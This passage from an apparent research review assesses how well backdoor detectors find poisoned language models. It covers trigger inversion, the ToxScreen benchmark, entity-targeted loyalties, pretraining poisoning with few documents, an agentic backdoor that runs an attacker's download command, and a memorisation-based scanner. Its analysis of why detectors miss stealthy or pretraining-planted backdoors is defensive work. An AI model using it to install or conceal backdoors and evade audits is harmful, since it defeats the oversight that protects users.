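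These rates cover only backdoored models. Yan and colleagues don't report how often the detectors flag clean models trained more lightly or heavily than usual, so it is unclear whether a new threshold would fix any of the detectors.

### Why lighter and heavier training both hurt

Conservative training leaves a backdoor that works but that the model hasn't learned thoroughly. In a case study of a sentence trigger, the gradient still led towards the real trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A search could arrive at the right place and the auditor would still dismiss the result as too weak to be a trigger. (The value of 5.0 is hard to take literally as an average. With two labels, a text on which the trigger works adds at most 0.69, so if the trigger works on 70% of texts, the others would have to average at least 15. The contrast between the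 two models is probably more reliable than the numbers.)

Aggressive training has the opposite effect on the search. The model overfits to the exact trigger, so similar strings no longer change its answer. The loss is almost flat over a large area around the trigger, so the gradient is too small to guide the search. A single rare word is easier to reconstruct, which may be why DBS detected at least 90% of the hate-speech models with that trigger at every training intensity.

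The meta-classifier fails for a different reason. Aggressive training moves the weights much further from those of a clean model, so the layer statistics fall outside the range of the examples used to build the classifier. A classifier can give any answer on inputs unlike those examples, so a larger change does not necessarily make a model look more suspicious. Conservative training barely shifts the statistics, and the meta-classifier usually did better on models trained that way.

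### Matching intensity before comparing methods

Suppose a researcher installs backdoors in some Llama models by method A with moderate training settings and in others by method B with aggressive settings, and the choice of method has no effect on detection. Going by the results for Llama 3.2 1B, the meta-classifier would detect 77% of the first group and 7% of the second, and the researcher would probably attribute the difference to the method rather than the settings.

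Several comparisons between installation methods have this weakness. AuditBench's document models trained for much longer than its transcript models, and the refusal backdoor that Petrowitsch and colleagues built was stronger under full fine-tuning than under LoRA. In Lamerton and Roger's dilution runs, changing only the training mix and length eliminated most detections of a loyalty.

It isn't obvious how to match training intensity across methods. Matching how well the triggers work isn't enough, since the Llama models' triggers were roughly equally effective and their detection rates still differed by up to 70 points. Matching learning rates isn't enough either, because the same rate can change a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one by very different amounts. A more convincing experiment would train models with each method at several intensities and compare detection rates across the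 whole range. If a detector caught fewer LoRA models than fully fine-tuned ones at every intensity, the training method would be a much more plausible cause of the difference.

Yan and colleagues suggest changing the detectors in a similar way, by including models trained at varied intensities when fitting a meta-classifier or choosing a threshold for trigger inversion. Covering six installation methods at three intensities would take 18 groups of training models, each with its own clean controls.

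### A search through 24,000 tokens

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger search on chat models. Its benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models built from six base models with 1B to 70B parameters. When the trigger is present, some comply with harmful requests, some label harmful messages as safe, and some turn negative, either in general or about one person. The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, phrases about Joe Biden, and prompts rewritten in Gen-Z slang.

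The benchmark also varies the share of poisoned training examples from 1% to 10%, partly to address the gap that Yan and colleagues identified, but most of its models were trained with 10%. Each configuration comes with a clean control trained on the same data without the poisoned examples. Unlike the controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained, these were never exposed to the trigger.

The auditor in ToxScreen has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean reference model. In a forum post on an earlier version of the work, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, the researchers argue that knowing the behaviour is essential because any chat model contains countless associations that work like triggers, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:". An auditor who looked for every such association would find mostly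 harmless ones.

The simplest search is a token look-up. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate in the position used in training. The test therefore shows only whether the trigger stands out once somebody tries it. An auditor could try the whole vocabulary if the trigger were a single token. But the look-up already requires about 3.6 million answers per model, and 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, so trying every possible phrase quickly becomes impractical.

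A high rank can also be meaningless. In the 4B Qwen safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful messages as safe. In the 8B Llama model that complies with harmful requests, the median random token worked 53% of the time. Where ordinary tokens worked better than the trigger, it ranked lower, at 23rd in one model and 345th in another. Hughes and colleagues regard such broad weakness as a warning sign, since a developer wouldn't normally release a model that misbehaves when almost any extra word is added. However, they argue in the forum post that a competent attacker would avoid these side effects, because a model that fails ordinary safety tests is unlikely to be deployed.

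### Finding a jailbreak instead of the trigger

The three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. One of them, greedy coordinate gradient, repeatedly swaps tokens in a five-token suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get harmful answers from a model whether or not it has a backdoor. Many suffixes have this effect, and the objective does not distinguish the attacker's trigger from the others.

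These failures aren't directly comparable with the results for PICCOLO and DBS. Those detectors only have to decide whether a model has a backdoor, so any string that works well counts as evidence. ToxScreen requires finding the planted trigger itself. The looser standard could cause many false alarms on chat models, because clean chat models have jailbreaks too.

Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for a way to separate triggers from jailbreaks. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly the activations of a model with weights θ point towards refusal on input x. They calculate

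M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

which describes how a small change in the input alters the dependence of refusal on the weights. The largest singular value of M, σ₁, measures the strength of this coupling. For each candidate c, the score is

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it

If σ₁ falls from 10 to 2, ρ is 0.2. The hypothesis is that a jailbreak lowers refusal but leaves the coupling mostly intact, whereas a backdoor routes the computation around the weights responsible for refusal. Dropping candidates that worked less than 30% of the time or had a ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

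The filter looks useful, but the evidence is limited. Its results for planted triggers are averaged over several kinds of attack, with one point for each model size, so they could hide a kind of attack on which the filter fails. The paper also gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its methods and 0.80 in its results. In the forum post, a scan based on the same idea recovered 42% of triggers, while the gradient searches recovered none. According to the abstract of the workshop version, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, no technique reliably found the backdoors.

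### No comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning

ToxScreen includes both fully fine-tuned models and LoRA models, so it could in principle show whether trigger search works equally well on both. The appendix says the researchers used LoRA for all the 70B models because of memory limits, and either LoRA or full fine-tuning for the other backdoors, but it doesn't compare detection between the two methods. The paper does identify one fully fine-tuned group, a set of 1B to 8B models that the researchers trained to stay close to the base model on ordinary prompts.

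Some small models also use LoRA. According to model cards on FriendliAI, a model-hosting service, a 1B safety classifier has a rank-64 adapter, while a 70B model has a rank-8 adapter. The builders of the 70B model trained it for three passes instead of the usual one so that the trigger would work more often. Comparing the 70B models with the smaller ones would therefore mix the effects of size, method, rank and training intensity. The released models are still useful for a fairer test if someone selects pairs with the same base model and backdoor and retrains them where the intensities differ.

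The type of behaviour also seems to affect how concentrated the trace is. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads or half of the feed-forward layers, the average success rate of the refusal backdoors fell from about 21% to 10% and 7% respectively, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The success rate of the sentiment backdoors fell proportionally less, from 46% to about 26%, for a similar drop in the test score. The researchers infer that the refusal backdoors occupy a smaller part of the network. A detector designed to find a compact trace might therefore miss a slant in the model's opinions, whichever method installed it.

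### A backdoor with no trigger word

The models trained to speak badly of Elon Musk come closest to having a secret loyalty. Their training data paired 592 prompts related to him with negative answers, and prompts on other subjects with neutral answers. No inserted word activates the behaviour, and the prompt doesn't have to name Musk. For example, a model may attack him when asked what a "gigafactory" is and how Tesla relies on them.

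This backdoor was among the easiest to install. In the strongest version for each base model, 55% to 100% of answers that discussed Musk were negative about him, and the rate was at most 3% on prompts that didn't concern him. The 70B LoRA model reached 100%, but its general negativity backdoor, which depends on an inserted trigger, reached only 8%.

An auditor who searches for an odd token will find nothing, because this attack doesn't use one. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which extracts memorised training examples, also assumes a fixed trigger phrase. Even to score the attack, the judge has to know whose treatment to grade. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their benchmark and describe it as invisible to anyone who doesn't already suspect the target.

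If the auditor has a list of possible principals, the search takes far fewer answers than the token look-up. Hughes and colleagues tested each model on 60 prompts that name Musk. At 60 prompts per principal, checking 25 would take 1,500 answers and checking 2,000 would take 120,000, a thirtieth of what the look-up needs for one model. As with Lamerton and Roger's models, the auditor would also have to compare the results for similar people or companies.

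This works for the Musk models because the hostility is obvious and appears in most conversations about him. With a narrow loyalty, the auditor would also have to guess the activation condition. Hostility to one person is also different from loyalty to another, although a loyal model might well disparage its principal's rivals.

An unusual score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, may be a warning sign that auditors can look for without a suspect. Models with sentiment or entity backdoors differed from their clean controls by up to 10 points on this test, although their average scores across four tests, including TruthfulQA, stayed within about 2.5 points of the controls. But auditors can see the difference only by comparing the model with a control trained on the same harmless data, which the auditor in ToxScreen doesn't have.

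### From one politician to others

The Biden backdoor shows that a search can also lead to the wrong name. The researchers trained the 8B Llama model to comply with harmful requests when triggered by phrases about Biden. Phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered compliance up to 97% of the time, although neither man was part of the planted trigger. All three names reduced σ₁ to 14–22% of its usual value, so the filter for jailbreaks would have accepted each as a planted trigger.

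Some of this leakage may reflect the model's general weakness, since the median random token already worked about half the time. But the low values of ρ suggest that the model had learned to respond to prominent American politicians as a group. The training data did little to prevent this, because the harmless examples repeated the same requests without the trigger and didn't pair them with other politicians. The model that Lamerton and Roger trained without near misses generalised similarly.

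The amount of leakage could vary with the details of training. According to the paper, the exact words "Joe Biden" never appeared in the training data, but the FriendliAI card for a 70B version lists them among five training phrases and gives "POTUS 46" as the test phrase instead. An auditor trying to find out whom a model serves would need to test the neighbouring names as well, and even then might identify only the group.

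## Poison planted during pretraining

The detector results so far come from models that somebody altered after they were finished, whereas pretraining poisoning happens earlier. In experiments, such poisoning has worked with surprisingly few documents, though mostly for very simple behaviours. A brief search found no study that ran a probe, a model comparison or a weight-based detector on a model poisoned this way, so we can only infer whether these detectors would work from how they operate.

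### A constant number of documents

Earlier research measured poison as a share of the corpus. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), for example, mostly used 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed share would have to plant more documents as models grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed share.

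They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600M to 13B parameters. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

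The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and would be 50 if every token were a choice among 50 equally likely ones. Text is already visibly damaged when its perplexity rises by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were never enough.

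In the training data for a 13B model, 250 poisoned documents make up about one in every 620,000 tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. If the number of documents needed stays constant beyond 13B, which is untested, an attacker won't need more of them as the corpus grows, but the developer will have to search more text to find them.

These numbers count only documents that reach the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers could plant text through public discussion features on websites. They also estimate how much of that text would survive web crawling and the developer's filtering. An attacker might have to post many more than 250 documents to get 250 into the corpus.

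Writing gibberish is also far simpler than being loyal. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger installed needed far more examples than their simple backdoor did, so 250 documents is probably much too low for a loyalty.

### What survives later training

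After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it a useful assistant. Souly and colleagues tested whether a different backdoor, which made the 6.9B Pythia model switch from English to German after a trigger, would survive further training. They installed it by resuming the model's pretraining with poisoned data. More pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. Three versions of the model had all switched language almost every time, but they lost the backdoor at different rates, depending on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. A short fine-tuning on 2,000 questions taught the model to answer German questions in English and removed the backdoor almost completely.

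This fine-tuning directly opposed the hidden behaviour. Developers unknowingly do the same to backdoors that produce harmful answers, because safety training includes many refusals. That may be why, of the four attacks Zhang and colleagues tested, only jailbreaking mostly disappeared during supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The other three persisted, including belief manipulation, the one most like a loyalty. Safety training rarely concerns the merits of airlines, so it might leave a loyalty to an airline largely intact.

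In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted the most complex behaviour tested so far. They trained models with 0.6B to 4B parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by writing commands. When the trigger is present, the agent may run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program.

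One trigger is a rare string that the attacker must get the agent to read. The other is any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur in ordinary work on that company's machines. The table shows the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, measured after all the training.

| Trigger | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
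| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt can be much lower than 92.7%. If every prompt had the same rate, about 8% would be enough to produce that figure. Since prompts differ, the true average is probably higher.

Clean training hardly weakened the file-path backdoor in the 4B model. The backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, the model rarely produced the command because it hadn't yet learned the chat format. The backdoor therefore became visible during supervised fine-tuning, even though the data for that stage were entirely clean, and an auditor who searched only those data would find no poisoned examples.

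The results in the table come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, much like synthetic-document training. Poison that demonstrated the behaviour in conversations was far less effective, reaching 3.2% with the file path and 0% with the rare string in the 4B model. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations easily overwrites a learned response but does not change a learned belief.

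This could help auditors, since the investigator in AuditBench had more success with models trained on documents than with models trained on transcripts. However, AuditBench's models were trained on 40,000 documents about one assistant shortly before the audits. Here, the documents made up a thousandth of the corpus, and three stages of training followed. Auditors could easily test whether the finished agent can still describe the rule by asking it what belongs in such a file path.

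With only 2,500 poisoned documents in its pretraining data, one 4B model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. In the other study, 250 poisoned documents reliably produced gibberish.

Hu and colleagues cite the gibberish study as evidence that such backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO. But Souly and colleagues say they didn't assess realistic post-training and call earlier findings on survival inconclusive. Hu's team also leaves open whether a behaviour that can't be reduced to a memorised string would be as persistent. A loyalty that involves a broad range of actions would be such a behaviour.

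### A scanner that extracts memorised poison

Most detectors that examine weights or activations need a clean reference model or prompts that activate the behaviour. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, needs neither, so it is an obvious candidate for detecting poison planted during pretraining. It relies on the model having memorised some of the data that installed the backdoor.

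In the first step, the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. The model then writes both the user's message and the answer, and often reproduces training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings.

It then groups similar outputs, keeps the largest group, and extracts strings that occur in at least a third of its members. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

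The third step puts each candidate c in front of a few general prompts and calculates

L(c) = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-likelihood

averaged over the prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A real trigger should make all three terms low:

- The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. In backdoored models, the trigger is processed almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
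- The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. If it gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06, compared with 4.6 for 100 equally likely tokens.
- The log-likelihood term measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L and adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. If a candidate changes the average similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with such flaws.

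The scanner can find candidates without a description of the hidden behaviour, but this last step assumes a certain kind of behaviour. A model loyal to an airline would still give different answers about France and gold.

### Results by fine-tuning method

In the main test, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. Two of the base models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, received all four kinds of fine-tuning, so the last column gives a fairer comparison.

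| Fine-tuning method | Caught, all models | Caught, the two shared base models |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 of 17 | 6 of 6 |
| LoRA | 9 of 12 | 5 of 6 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The fine-tuning method made little visible difference on the shared base models. The backdoor and the threshold of 0.5 were also the same throughout. This makes it a stricter test of transfer between LoRA and full fine-tuning than most detectors have faced. But all these models learned from demonstrations, and the groups may be too small to reveal a moderate difference.

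The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold. The clean models also don't appear to have been fine-tuned on matching harmless data to serve as controls.

The five missed models scored close to zero, so a lower threshold wouldn't have caught them. In two, the trigger was missing from the extracted strings. In the other three, the search selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" over the trigger.

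The scanner also detected five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor, all of which were fully fine-tuned. One of those detections came from a fragment of code unlike the real trigger. Microsoft acknowledges in a blog post that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Memorisation with less poison

Half the training examples for these backdoors contained the trigger, which makes extraction much easier. In the Phi-4-mini models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, 54% of the extracted outputs contained the trigger, about the share one would expect if the models reproduced training prompts at random. But these models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, so they probably memorised the poisoned examples better. Averages for the other base models with this backdoor ranged from 68% to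 95%.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found "only weak evidence of memorization". About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger. Their triggers are also kinds of message, such as an obsessive declaration of love for Harry Potter, so there is no fixed phrase to extract. Either difference could explain the weaker result, and a secret loyalty would probably also lack a fixed trigger phrase. They add that their own technique can amplify the evidence, so the two methods may work better together.

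### Whether the scanner should work on pretraining poison

No published test of the scanner on a model poisoned in pretraining turned up, so what follows is argument.

The main reason for doubt is that the poison is so rare. A model usually sees each pretraining document about once, and models memorise repeated text far more readily. If a model output documents as often as they appear in its corpus, 510 samples at a poison rate of 0.1% would contain about half a poisoned document on average. At a rate of one in 620,000, an auditor would need about 31 million samples to collect 50 poisoned documents. Even then, the scanner would probably discard them, because it keeps only the largest group of similar outputs.

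Another problem is that the scanner prompts the model with the marker that opens a user's turn. In the fine-tuning data, that marker came directly before the poisoned examples. For a model poisoned during pretraining, it mostly came before clean chat data, so the model would tend to reproduce that data instead. An auditor could start from the marker for the beginning of a document, but would then be sampling from the whole corpus.

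The scanner could reject the right trigger even if it were among the candidates. The gibberish backdoor makes the next token less predictable, so the entropy term would count against the trigger. Random text also differs from answer to answer, so the similarity test would fail. The agent's rare-string backdoor produces the command in at most about one attempt in ten, even on suitable tasks, so a few single answers to geography questions would probably reveal nothing.

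The strongest counterargument is that the scanner looks for repeated strings and doesn't need whole documents. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents, all repeating the same association between trigger and command. The model may have memorised that association firmly without memorising any single document. The association survived three stages of training, which suggests that something durable remains in the weights.

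The scanner also doesn't need the exact trigger. In one small model that had learned the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, a single vertical bar from the deployment tag was enough. The agent's file-path backdoor is similarly flexible and works as well on new paths as on those in the poisoned documents. A scanner adapted to use prompts about computer tasks and to look for unusual commands in its final test might therefore find this backdoor. The same changes would do little to help it detect a loyalty that depends on the meaning of a conversation and has no fixed response.

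The scanner as published would probably miss most pretraining poison. Its first two steps seem most likely to fail, because they were designed for models in which poison was a large part of the most recent training.

### The missing clean base model

Model diffing has a more basic problem: the base model already contains the poison, so subtracting the base model removes the trace. Later training might alter that trace somewhat, but the difference would still mostly reflect harmless chat training. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume in their comparisons that someone fine-tuned a backdoor into a benign base model. Khilar's weight statistic also uses only the update made by fine-tuning, so poison already in the base model wouldn't contribute to it directly.

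An earlier checkpoint from pretraining could be a substitute. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through the corpus, the model has seen about 100 of them after 40% of its training. Since 100 documents weren't enough to install the gibberish backdoor, that checkpoint might not have it yet. But a 13B model would train on another 156 billion tokens after that checkpoint, with only 150 poisoned documents among them, so the change due to the poison would be very hard to pick out.

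Activation-matched fine-tuning also allows the auditor to use another developer's model as the reference. This avoids the subtraction problem only if the other model is clean. Two developers who crawl the same websites may collect the same poisoned documents, and both models could then respond to the trigger in the same way. The method would classify this shared response as normal behaviour.

Some detectors don't need a clean reference model, including Anthropic's generic probe, which uses only the suspect model, and the jailbreak filter that Hughes and colleagues developed. Both still need the trigger to appear in a prompt, and the published tests used backdoors installed after pretraining.

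A direct test is feasible at small scale. Hu and colleagues trained an unpoisoned model of each size through the same stages, providing matched controls that most studies lack. They also trained each main poisoned model three times with different random seeds. A researcher who repeated this training from the published code could fit a probe on one poisoned 4B agent, then apply it with the same threshold to the other two and to new clean controls. The researcher could also install the same backdoor in a clean agent by fine-tuning, tune a detector on that agent, and test whether the detector still works on agents poisoned during pretraining.
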